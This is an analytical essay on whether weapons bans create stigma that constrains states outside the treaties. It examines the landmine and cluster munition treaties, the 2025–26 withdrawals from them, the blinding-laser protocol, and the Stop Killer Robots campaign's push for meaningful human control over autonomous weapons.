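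Some non-members treat cluster munitions as shameful when an enemy uses them. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaigns' research arm, counts protests by Israel and Cambodia over alleged attacks on them as a sign that the stigma extends to states outside the treaty. Israel's protest is weak evidence of this, because a state can accuse an enemy without giving anything up, and Israel was about to make cluster munitions for the United States.

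Treaty members carried out most of the stockpile destruction. Members of the mine ban had destroyed more than 53 million mines by about 2017, while non-members may still have held 50 million. All 42 members of the cluster convention that declared stocks have destroyed them, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. CSIS counted 47 countries that had cluster bombs and had not signed the convention.

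The casualty figures cover other explosive remnants of war as well as mines, so they are a rough measure of the ban's effect. Researchers recorded about 9,000 dead and injured in 1999, fewer than 4,000 in 2013, about 4,700 in 2022 and 6,929 in 2025. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the mine treaty. Casualties rose in Syria because people were returning home to land that armies and militias had mined earlier. Cluster munitions caused 1,063 casualties in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in the previous year, according to the demining charity MAG (2026). Ukraine had 927 of them, most from attacks rather than old submunitions.

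### Stigma or convenience

An army may give up a weapon because it has become disreputable or because it no longer wants it, and both happened at once with landmines and cluster munitions. Anti-personnel mines were losing favour with some soldiers before the treaty. A 1996 study of 26 conflicts, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, found that the mines had rarely made a decisive difference. In the same year a group of retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the Gulf War, urged President Clinton in a newspaper advertisement to ban them. Their support helped the campaign, but it also suggests that armies lost little by giving up mines.

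The banned weapons were also easy to replace. The mine treaty allows anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by hand. The cluster convention exempts some advanced munitions that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and attack a single target, so European states that owned such shells could join and keep them. The United States, which did not join the convention, developed a rocket warhead that scatters tungsten fragments and leaves no live submunitions behind. It had its own reasons to want one, since unexploded American submunitions had killed American soldiers in the Gulf War.

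The best way to separate the two causes is to look at what a holdout did when it still wanted the weapon. American policy on cluster munitions comes close to such a case. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon ordered its forces to stop using, after 2018, any cluster munition that left more than one per cent of its submunitions unexploded. The timing suggests that the treaty talks had some influence, and the Pentagon probably hoped to head off stronger demands. But engineers did not produce enough replacements in time, and the Pentagon cancelled the deadline in November 2017, so the restriction never took effect.

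In a second case, the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen dropped British-made cluster bombs that Britain had sold to Saudi Arabia decades earlier, before the ban. The discovery embarrassed the British government, which had since joined the treaty. In December 2016 the coalition admitted using the bombs and promised to stop using that type. Two months later investigators found remnants of cluster rockets from a new attack, made in Brazil, which is not a member of the treaty. Britain's embarrassment changed which cluster munitions the coalition used, but apparently did not stop it from using them.

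The evidence supports a moderate version of Bower's argument. Disapproval made the weapons harder to sell, finance and defend in public, especially in Western democracies, and it probably made governments quicker to drop weapons they had doubts about. There is no clear case of a state outside the treaties giving up one of these weapons while its armed forces still thought they needed it.

### American weapons for Ukraine

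Ukraine badly needed artillery ammunition in 2023, and the United States had large stocks of cluster shells. President Biden approved the first delivery that July and called it a very difficult decision. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven transfers by October 2024.

The administration's defence of the decision is evidence of some stigma. It stressed that Ukraine would use the shells on its own territory, avoid cities, record where it had fired them and clear the ground afterwards, and it claimed that the shells had a low failure rate. It would not have given such assurances for ordinary artillery. Britain, Canada and Spain said they disagreed, but none of them reduced its cooperation with the United States. American officials had to explain themselves for a few days, which was a real but small burden.

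The United States also departed from its limits on anti-personnel mines. In June 2022 President Biden restored President Obama's limits, which President Trump had loosened in 2020. In November 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, arguing that their batteries run down within days or weeks, after which they cannot explode. Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, so the United States, which had not joined, was now supplying a banned weapon to a member.

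The Trump administration has since dropped the earlier limits again, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). American policy on mines loosened under Republican presidents in 2004, 2020 and 2025 and tightened under Democratic ones in 2014 and 2022. The stigma seems to have taken hold in one party and its voters. If both parties and the armed forces had accepted the norm, a change of president would not keep reversing the policy.

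American forces may also have laid mines themselves. Researchers found images suggesting that aircraft scattered anti-vehicle mines near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, using a system called Gator. The treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, but Gator canisters normally carry both kinds. The White House declined to comment.

American diplomacy has become less cautious too. The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2015 on a resolution supporting the cluster convention. The United States had never opposed it until December 2025, when it and Russia cast the only votes against. The resolution passed with 138 votes, 25 of them from countries that have not joined the convention. Many non-members are therefore willing to support the norm, but voting for the resolution does not require them to do anything.

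In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private firms. One of the firms is Bulgarian, and Bulgaria is a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania, which had no cluster munitions, became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. At least 47 countries criticised the decision, according to Human Rights Watch, and nobody imposed sanctions.

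Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well, and Finland soon announced that it planned to leave too. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, and all five governments cited the military threat from Russia.

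The treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal until the war is over, so in July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the move, according to *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* on the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. They still count Ukraine as a member and consider it in breach. Ukraine makes and lays anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed ones that drones drop.

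The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members in late 2025. Five countries have since left and Lebanon has joined, so it now has 162 members, with 35 countries outside. The cluster munitions convention has 112 members, because Vanuatu joined a few months after Lithuania left. The losses are few, but they matter because the countries that left are European, and a land war with Russia is when a European army would most want mines.

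Finland stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty for years because its plans for defending its long border with Russia depended on mines. It joined in 2012 anyway and destroyed about a million mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Finland now plans to start producing a million new mines in 2028. According to the same article, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, nearly a third of what all non-members may have held around 2017.

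The treaty persuaded Finland to give up a weapon its army valued, a better result than any among the states that never joined. But Finland took that step when Russia seemed less dangerous, and it reversed course within four years of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ban's most lasting effect there may be a shortage of mines. Because Finland destroyed its stock, it has to build up production again, and it will spend several years outside the treaty with few or no mines to lay.

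### Does leaving openly show that the norm is strong?

Defenders of the treaties point out that the five countries followed the rules. They gave notice, waited six months and explained their reasons, when they could have remained members and laid mines in secret. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine campaign, says the withdrawals and new production "do not define the treaty". She points to Lebanon, which joined in the middle of a conflict.

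This argument confuses respect for treaty law with stigma. By leaving formally, the five showed that they take treaty law seriously, as one would expect of small countries that rely on international law for their protection. But a government that found mines shameful would be reluctant to say it wanted them. Poland has announced its plans publicly, and its officials have even talked of exporting mines to allies. Eva Maria Fischer of the charity Handicap International, who supports the ban, warned in November 2026 that countries increasingly see mines as a legitimate weapon again.

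The treaty's terms also explain some of the openness. A member that waits until war breaks out cannot legally leave during the war, as Ukraine found. A country that fears invasion and wants to obey the law therefore has to leave publicly and in peacetime. Its openness is evidence that it respects the exit clause.

Gabelnick has also suggested that the governments mainly want to show their citizens that they are doing something. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) quotes her as asking how mines could protect anyone against drone attacks. If she is right, the withdrawals are stronger evidence that the stigma has weakened than they would be if mines were militarily essential, because politicians would be acquiring mines to win the public approval they won in 1997 by giving them up.

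The defenders' strongest point is that no country outside Russia's neighbourhood has followed the five that withdrew. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. In 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision and argued that weakening the ban would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. The lack of further withdrawals could mean that the norm is real and gives way only under a severe threat, or that it is weak and most members have never had a reason to break it.

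Relations among allies may soon provide better evidence. Germany, which remains in the Mine Ban Treaty, is stationing a permanent brigade in Lithuania. The treaty forbids German soldiers to help lay anti-personnel mines or encourage anyone else to do so. If Lithuania limits its minefields to keep German help, the ban will have restrained a country that left it. If German commanders instead quietly plan around Lithuanian mines, the stigma will have had almost no effect on Lithuania.

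## Blinding lasers: a ban agreed before the weapon was in use

In October 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers built to blind people permanently. These weapons were only just reaching production, whereas the landmine and cluster munition treaties dealt with weapons that armies already held by the million. The United States, China and Russia have all joined the ban, known as Protocol IV. In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented it as the model for a treaty on killer robots, and it remains the preventive ban that campaigners cite most often as a precedent for AI.

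### Nine years of persuasion

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s, first to measure the distance to a target and later to guide bombs. The eye focuses some of these beams onto the retina, where they cause burns, often in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light.

In October 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to condemn the use of lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in the weapons objected and that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the United Nations that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

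The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck worked as a lawyer, then held four meetings of experts. The first, in June 1989, brought together weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers, who decided the problem needed closer study. In mid-1990 a second group examined what battlefield lasers would do to the eye. That November surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because governments opposed to new rules were arguing that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him.

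The comparison with conventional weapons weakened that argument. Weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, so many soldiers blinded by a laser would otherwise have survived with a wound. Blinded soldiers never return to duty, while about half of wounded soldiers return within fifty days, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996).

At the last meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but most recommended a new protocol to the CCW.

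Governments did not act on this for several years. They agreed in 1993 to review the CCW because of landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for any other subject. The ICRC sent delegates to governments and recruited medical associations and veterans' groups. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

### Why the United States changed sides

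The review conference was likely to decide by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the ban. American companies had been developing lasers to use against sights and eyes since the mid-1970s. In 1988 Army lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser would not cause "unnecessary suffering", the legal ground for prohibiting a weapon that harms soldiers. In February 1995 President Clinton told members of Congress that talks on lasers would distract from landmines.

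Two disclosures that spring made the weapons look less remote. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was advertising a portable "laser disturber" that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. In May Human Rights Watch described ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on a rifle. According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), it could burn out a retina from up to 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) away.

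In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking for a policy against blinding. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for the rifle-mounted system. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and would support a treaty against them. His deputy cancelled the system on 5 October, while the negotiators in Vienna were finishing the text.

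Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and the ICRC's own contacts with prompting the Pentagon to review its policy. She worked for the ICRC, and Peters, who gives a similar account, was a consultant for Human Rights Watch. The dates support their accounts, but the campaigners also faced little resistance. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said many people were uncomfortable with the weapons and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for them. By some estimates the United States had spent over $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. Perry found that few senior officers thought blinding useful or appropriate. Early in 1995 the American commander in Somalia, Anthony Zinni, had refused to let his troops dazzle people with the experimental lasers they had brought.

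American forces also had reason to fear that others would use the weapon against them. A Marine Corps document warned that marines who pointed binoculars or rangefinders at the enemy risked permanent blindness. The ICRC told the conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts thought rich countries would be the only ones with the weapon for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this persuaded armies that they would be safer if nobody had it. The ban offered the United States this protection, and its officers hardly wanted the weapon anyway.

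The American reversal shows that a campaign can win over a powerful holdout. It is not evidence that a treaty can change the behaviour of states that refuse to join it, because Perry changed the policy six weeks before the treaty existed, and the United States then helped to write it.

### What the ban left out

The ICRC had proposed the rule "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". France, Germany and many others supported it, but the United States and Britain opposed it. The two governments feared that soldiers, who already used lasers every day to find ranges and mark targets, would face war crimes charges if they blinded someone by accident. The German delegation replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers becoming victims.

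A few of the most concerned states worked out the central compromise and presented it to the others as the only possible one. The compromise closely follows Perry's announcement. Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, including an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The French delegation understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded the negotiators to state that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

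For all other lasers, states only have to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people, such as training their troops. The protocol does not cover blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military use, which includes attacks on optical equipment. This is the largest gap in the ban, because a laser fired at someone holding binoculars blinds the person and leaves the binoculars undamaged. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could honestly call this a side effect, but the text does not rule out that claim.

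The protocol does not ban production either. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that such a ban would need inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. An Austrian proposal for members to consult each other about compliance also lapsed for lack of time.

In a memorandum of 1 November 1995, Army lawyers claimed that the negotiators had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Two members of Congress complained, and in May 1996 Perry rejected this interpretation in writing. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

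In its first months, the norm against blinding lasers went further than the protocol's wording. The manufacturer had described the rifle-mounted system as a device for jamming optical equipment, so the Army could have argued that the protocol allowed it, but the Pentagon cancelled it. There were also signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market.

### Has the ban held?

Protocol IV entered into force on 30 July 1998 and now has more than a hundred member states. The United States joined in 2009. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) wrote that no member had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in war. Human Rights Watch claimed the same year that nobody, including non-members, had produced the weapons, and suggested that stigma was part of the reason.

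These claims are too strong for the years before the ban. Norinco had a product on sale, and American companies had built prototypes. In a June 1997 document, the CIA attributed more than 4,000 eye casualties among Iranian soldiers to Iraqi lasers during the 1980–1988 war, and took the number as a sign that Iraq had used some of the lasers to blind soldiers deliberately. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that an American soldier looking through a rangefinder in the 1991 Gulf War saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and was immediately blinded. Ordinary rangefinders can cause such injuries too, so intent is hard to prove. But if the CIA was right, the weapon had already been in use for years when governments banned it.

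Since 1995 armies have turned to dazzlers, lasers meant to overwhelm a person's sight briefly. The protocol allows them because it prohibits only permanent blindness. As the ban was taking effect, Human Rights Watch complained in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that American laser programmes were undermining its purpose. The examples included a green laser that a Californian company was reportedly developing to protect the White House from light aircraft. In 2006 *The Army Lawyer*, a US Army legal journal, published an article called "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons", and American troops used dazzlers in Iraq.

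Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser strong enough to blind someone temporarily at one range will blind them permanently at a shorter one. A soldier can therefore destroy someone's sight with a laser that its manufacturer designed in good faith as a dazzler.

Most recent reports concern lasers that ships or bases have aimed at foreign crews. In 2018 the Pentagon said lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. China denied it. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a green laser. China said its crew had only been measuring distance and speed. In November 2025 Britain said a Russian spy ship had pointed lasers at the pilots of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. None of these crews reported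 permanent blindness, and China's denials suggest that it does not want to be known for attacking people's eyes.

The core of the ban therefore seems to have held. But nobody inspects for compliance, and an army that can legally dazzle its enemies gives up little by not blinding them. Where drones are common, many soldiers also watch the enemy on a screen, and a laser can ruin the camera but cannot reach their eyes. The protocol has not yet been tested as the mine ban was in Finland, where the army decided that it needed the prohibited weapon.

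### Why this ban was possible

The ban was defined by blindness, an effect that anyone can recognise but that was awkward to define in detail. An eye specialist told the negotiators that the standard measure of blindness, which doctors use for conditions such as cataracts, does not suit laser injuries, because a laser destroys patches of the retina rather than blurring the whole view. The negotiators kept the measure because no other was internationally recognised. States could accept this imprecision because they knew what they were giving up and the ban did not affect the lasers they relied on.

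People could also easily imagine the injury. Rosert and Sauer observe that blindness was familiar even though the weapon was not. The cover of a 1994 ICRC brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which gave the ICRC an image of victims before any victims of the new weapon were publicly known. Gas had itself been the subject of an earlier preventive ban, as Crootof notes. In 1899 states agreed to ban projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but this did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. Generals in that war thought gas might break the deadlock in the trenches, whereas few officers expected blinding lasers to be decisive.

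The campaign worked mainly through expert evidence and private talks with officials. Rosert and Sauer contrast this with the landmine campaign, which openly shamed governments. Their account fits most of the states that came to support the ban, but fits the United States less well. In January 1995, after the ICRC had been presenting its evidence for years, the American delegation still opposed a protocol. The Pentagon changed its position only after Human Rights Watch had exposed its programmes and members of Congress had taken up the issue, so some public embarrassment helped to win over the last opponent.

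Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions. They have neither a clear boundary nor a characteristic injury, and armies value them highly. Crootof compared them with weapons that states had banned successfully and found only one clear point in favour of a ban, the commitment of campaigners. Rosert and Sauer likewise doubt that the killer robots campaign can succeed by copying earlier ones. A narrower rule would come closer to Protocol IV. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn proposes banning systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulating the rest. That would give governments a clearer line, but some would still have to give up a weapon they want. Superintelligence is further from the laser case, because its developers expect enormous benefits from it and nobody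 can point to a familiar injury that it would cause. The argument about proliferation applies best to both, since a government may prefer that nobody has a technology if it expects its rivals to get it soon. That argument was easier to accept for lasers because American officers could do without them.

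## How Stop Killer Robots borrowed from the nuclear and landmine campaigns

The ban on blinding lasers gave Stop Killer Robots a legal precedent, but the coalition's people and methods came mainly from the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch, which also chairs the international campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, founded the coalition with six other organisations in October 2012 and coordinated it until 2021. By the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

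### The people

Two senior staff at Stop Killer Robots worked on the nuclear ban treaty, according to its *About Us* profiles. Clare Conboy, the head of campaigns, served on ICAN's steering group and helped run the photo, video and social media teams during the 2017 negotiations. Elizabeth Minor, head of policy since August 2025, was among the campaigners who persuaded negotiators to include aid for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land in the treaty.

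Mines Action Canada, the Canadian partner of the landmine campaign, managed the money and staff of Stop Killer Robots until 2025, when the coalition became an independent association in Geneva. In April 2025 its postal address there was care of ICAN.

Among governments, Austria is the clearest link between the nuclear and autonomous weapons campaigns. Alexander Kmentt, who heads disarmament policy at the Austrian foreign ministry, organised the 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons and presided over the first meeting of the ban treaty's members in 2022. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, with 144 states and more than 1,000 participants. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the coalition helped Austria bring in governments and held its own forum alongside the conference. Kmentt spoke at the forum, as did Jody Williams, who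 shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign.

Austria ended both conferences with a document that other states could endorse, the pledge in 2014 and the chair's summary in 2024. The summary called for new law on autonomous weapons. A year later, about 40 states had endorsed it, although more than 120 said they wanted a treaty.

Beatrice Fihn, the former head of ICAN, now directs the Lex International Fund, a philanthropic fund for developing international law, according to *Beatrice Fihn*, a profile from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She has no post at Stop Killer Robots, so she is an example of a campaigner bringing experience from the nuclear ban to treaty work in general.

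### The methods

Rosert and Sauer attribute ICAN's success in getting a treaty to drawing the public back into the nuclear debate, reviving the scientific evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people, and building a coalition with academics, former statesmen and governments without nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots has copied much of this. Its two latest annual reports each have a chapter on raising awareness and "building stigma". In the year to March 2025 it gave $232,280 in small grants to members, who ran national campaigns in 26 countries. By then 132 members of parliament had signed its pledge to press their governments for a treaty.

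The scientific evidence is the hardest part to copy. ICAN could cite decades of research on burns, fallout and radiation sickness, but nobody has comparable data on people harmed by autonomous weapons.

The financial campaign has had to change as well. PAX, which sits on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, could name the companies that build nuclear weapons and the banks that lend to them. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots and the fund manager Etica Funds launched a statement in which investors call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The coalition says the statement is partly meant to make investors aware that governments have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. Without one, a bank can't easily tell which companies to avoid.

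### Six lessons from the nuclear ban treaty

After states adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, Mines Action Canada published six lessons from it for the campaign against autonomous weapons.

Its first piece of advice is to ban a weapon before anyone uses it. The ban on blinding laser weapons supports this advice, but some autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, were already in service by 2017.

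Campaigners should also keep talking about victims, law and morality when officials want to talk about strategy. In the nuclear talks, this approach gave every government a reason to take part, because the effects of a nuclear explosion, such as ruined harvests, cross borders. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because a drone that kills the wrong person in one country does not harm people in the next. Governments may well fear that such drones will spread to their neighbours, but that is a traditional security argument.

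Two of the lessons concern who counts as a serious participant. Critics called supporters of the nuclear ban emotional and its opponents realistic. Mines Action Canada answers that people who put state security first are acting on values too. It also objects to colonial attitudes, such as a British ambassador's claim in 2016 that the states pushing for the ban, unlike those opposing it, had no security concerns. It sees the same attitude in the assumption that only "we" will have autonomous weapons.

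Governments should also listen to scientists. After 1945 they ignored warnings from nuclear scientists, and by 2017 thousands of AI and robotics researchers were asking for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The remaining lesson is that a treaty can affect even states outside it by building a norm. It is the only one of the six that deals directly with holdouts. The evidence for it was the angry reaction of Britain, France and the United States, but they would probably have reacted angrily to a useless treaty too. The other five lessons are mostly about how to get a treaty adopted, which is understandable because in 2017 the nuclear ban treaty had been adopted but had no record to learn from.

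### The claim that treaties work without the major powers

Stop Killer Robots made a similar claim in its *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for activists that it updated in February 2020. Mary Wareham, then the coalition's coordinator, wrote there that the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons were reducing human suffering "even without the signatures of all the major military powers".

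This claim is reasonable for landmines, given how far casualties fell in the landmine treaty's first fifteen years, but it was premature for nuclear weapons because the nuclear ban treaty was not yet in force.

Wareham's claim is about suffering, though, and a treaty can reduce suffering without changing what any holdout does, if its members were causing much of the harm and keep their promises. This worked for landmines because many small and medium-sized states had made or laid them. The kit lists Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain, the United States and China as the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons. If they all stay outside a treaty, its members will have much less to give up than the landmine treaty's members did, at least until the technology spreads.

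Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) claims that clear prohibitions create a stigma that "can influence even states not party" to a treaty. The record on landmines and cluster munitions supports this only where armies already had doubts about the weapon.

### What the campaign asks for now

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a briefing for diplomats, says a treaty should ban autonomous weapons that target people or do not allow meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but states would have to keep them under control, partly by limiting where and for how long they operate. Diplomats call this mix of bans and rules a two-tier approach.

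The British organisation Article 36, a member of Stop Killer Robots' steering committee, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The coalition's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* explains that this requires a person to be able to judge the likely effects of an attack morally and legally, explain them afterwards and take responsibility for them. The user must therefore understand roughly how the weapon works and what surroundings it will operate in. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, and the user must be able to limit where and for how long it operates. Human Rights Watch adds that the ban should cover systems whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable or impossible to explain.

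None of this is specified in numbers. The coalition would probably accept a munition that searches for radars for half an hour over a few square kilometres of open sea. If the same munition searched a whole province for two days, the operator could not know what it would come across, and the coalition would probably say that nobody controlled it. Governments would have to settle the cases in between.

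The ban on targeting people is stricter, since it would apply even when a person is in control. It would cover weapons that react to signs of a human being, such as weight, heat or sound. The coalition argues that such weapons reduce people to objects, and that bias in the software could make some groups more likely to be targeted. A munition that recognises tanks would stay legal even though it kills the crew, much as the Mine Ban Treaty allows anti-vehicle mines.

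The nuclear ban treaty forbids members to own nuclear weapons of any kind, whereas the coalition's treaty would let members keep thousands of autonomous weapons. Military powers would find the coalition's treaty easier to join, but it would probably create less stigma. In 2016, *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*, by Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, argued for a complete ban over regulation because a ban is clearer, leaves less room for interpretation and "creates greater stigma against the weapons".

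The retreat is smaller than it looks because the definition has also changed. In 2016 the coalition used "fully autonomous weapons" for machines that attack without any human input, and wanted to ban them all. It now calls a much wider range of systems autonomous and wants to ban some of them. Under both definitions, it asks states to outlaw weapons that nobody meaningfully controls.

A permitted category can also help campaigners, as it did when Britain defended its "smart" cluster munitions as reliable. A government that claims to keep its drones under human control could be embarrassed in the same way. But its claim would be harder to check, because anyone could count the failed submunitions, while nobody can tell from a crater how well an operator understood the weapon.

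### Rosert and Sauer's critique

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer compared Stop Killer Robots with the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied them too closely. They are friendly critics, and Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and engineers that helped found the campaign.

They thought the coalition was right to copy the earlier campaigns in raising awareness, supplying governments with expertise and building alliances, which had helped before and were helping again. But they objected to how the coalition described the problem and to its plan to take the talks out of the CCW.

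Their main complaint was that the coalition presented autonomous weapons as a category, like mines, although autonomy is a function. The same system may be more autonomous at one moment than the next, or find targets by itself but wait for an order before firing. Campaigners create stigma by drawing a bright line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, but a single autonomous weapon could fall on either side of that line depending on its settings.

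The effects of autonomous weapons don't help the campaign's case either. Landmine campaigners could say that mines maim civilians, and opponents of blinding lasers could say that blinding is cruel. But autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound, and in 2020 there were no photographs of victims and no statistics showing a humanitarian crisis.

The coalition's legal argument was that autonomous weapons, like mines, are indiscriminate because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer warned that better technology might overcome this objection. Mines will never be able to recognise a child, but image recognition is improving, and autonomous weapons might one day comply with the laws of war at least as well as remotely controlled weapons. Even opponents accept that some uses would already be lawful, such as attacks in places without civilians. Autonomous weapons do violate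 the principle of meaningful human control, but that principle is not yet a binding rule.

Finally, they thought the name "killer robots" did harm as well as good. Journalists like it and often illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator. But it makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which lets governments that oppose a treaty call the talks premature. The impression that blinding lasers were science fiction had delayed action on them too.

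Rosert and Sauer advised the coalition to argue from human dignity, on the grounds that it is wrong to let a machine decide who dies, however accurate the machine is. They thought the public would react more strongly to this argument and that no improvement in sensors could refute it. They also advised the coalition to stop asking for a ban and instead ask states to accept a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, which would cover any future machine.

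### Can a treaty ban something that is not a class of weapon?

Governments disagree about whether to define autonomous weapons before regulating them, a question Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute discusses on the Red Cross's law and policy blog. India wants a definition first so that states know what they are regulating, while Pakistan considers one unnecessary for a capability that armies can add to existing weapons.

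Bruun finds that states have used earlier treaties to ban weapons by their physical description, but also to ban effects, such as permanent blindness, and uses, such as dropping incendiary bombs on military targets among civilians. Some rules concern functions, including the rule on mines, which depends on whether a person's presence or contact sets off the explosion. She suggests that states could likewise prohibit autonomous functions that leave the user without the necessary control over targeting.

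The mine example is the strongest part of this reply. The Mine Ban Treaty allows devices that a soldier sets off by hand, and some devices work either way, so the same device can be legal or illegal depending on whether a soldier or the victim sets it off. The coalition wants a very similar distinction for autonomous weapons, and the treaty's members already accept the one for mines.

Bruun shows that lawyers can write such a ban, but Rosert and Sauer mainly doubted that people would feel strongly about it, and Bruun agrees with them that autonomous weapons have no characteristic effect. She also observes that military usefulness has shaped past agreements more than anything else, and that the CCW has mostly banned weapons that armies did not want. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover weapons that armies do want.

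Human Rights Watch argues that a ban would not hold back useful technology. Lasers are still common in eye surgery despite the ban on blinding laser weapons, and chemical companies still trade under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also proposes that the treaty begin with a general duty to keep human control over the use of force. Because this duty applies to conduct, it would cover technology that the drafters had not foreseen.

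### Is human dignity a better argument?

The dignity argument is weak because many accepted weapons, such as cruise missiles, also cannot recognise their victims as human. Campaigners can reply that a person chose the missile's target and is responsible for that choice. But this reply rests mainly on responsibility rather than dignity, and a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can be responsible too.

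The dignity argument is hardest to defend if the technology improves as Rosert and Sauer think it might. Suppose autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did in the same battles. Anyone who relied on dignity would have to say that machines should still not choose whom to kill, and accept the extra deaths. Some people would, just as they would reject torture even if it saved lives, but governments would find that position uncomfortable to explain to the families of the dead.

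Dignity also has less legal support than the arguments for earlier weapons bans. According to Rosert and Sauer, those arguments rested on the suffering of soldiers or the danger to civilians, both of which the laws of war already covered. Human Rights Watch finds support for dignity in human rights treaties and in the cluster munitions convention, but the convention's references to dignity concern help for survivors, not the reason for the ban.

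### How the message changed

The coalition has since moved most of the way towards Rosert and Sauer's position, though not necessarily because of them. Its November 2019 treaty proposal already included a duty to keep human control, as Rosert and Sauer acknowledged in their article. The *Campaigner's Kit* of February 2020 still called for a pre-emptive ban on development, production and use, and said the goal had not changed since the coalition began. It described human control as "the positive way of framing this goal".

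By the year to March 2024, Stop Killer Robots had reversed the order. The mission statement in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) begins with human control and limits the ban to systems that target people or lack such control. In the following year's mission statement, the campaign asks for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, still sums up civil society's position as support for a pre-emptive ban.

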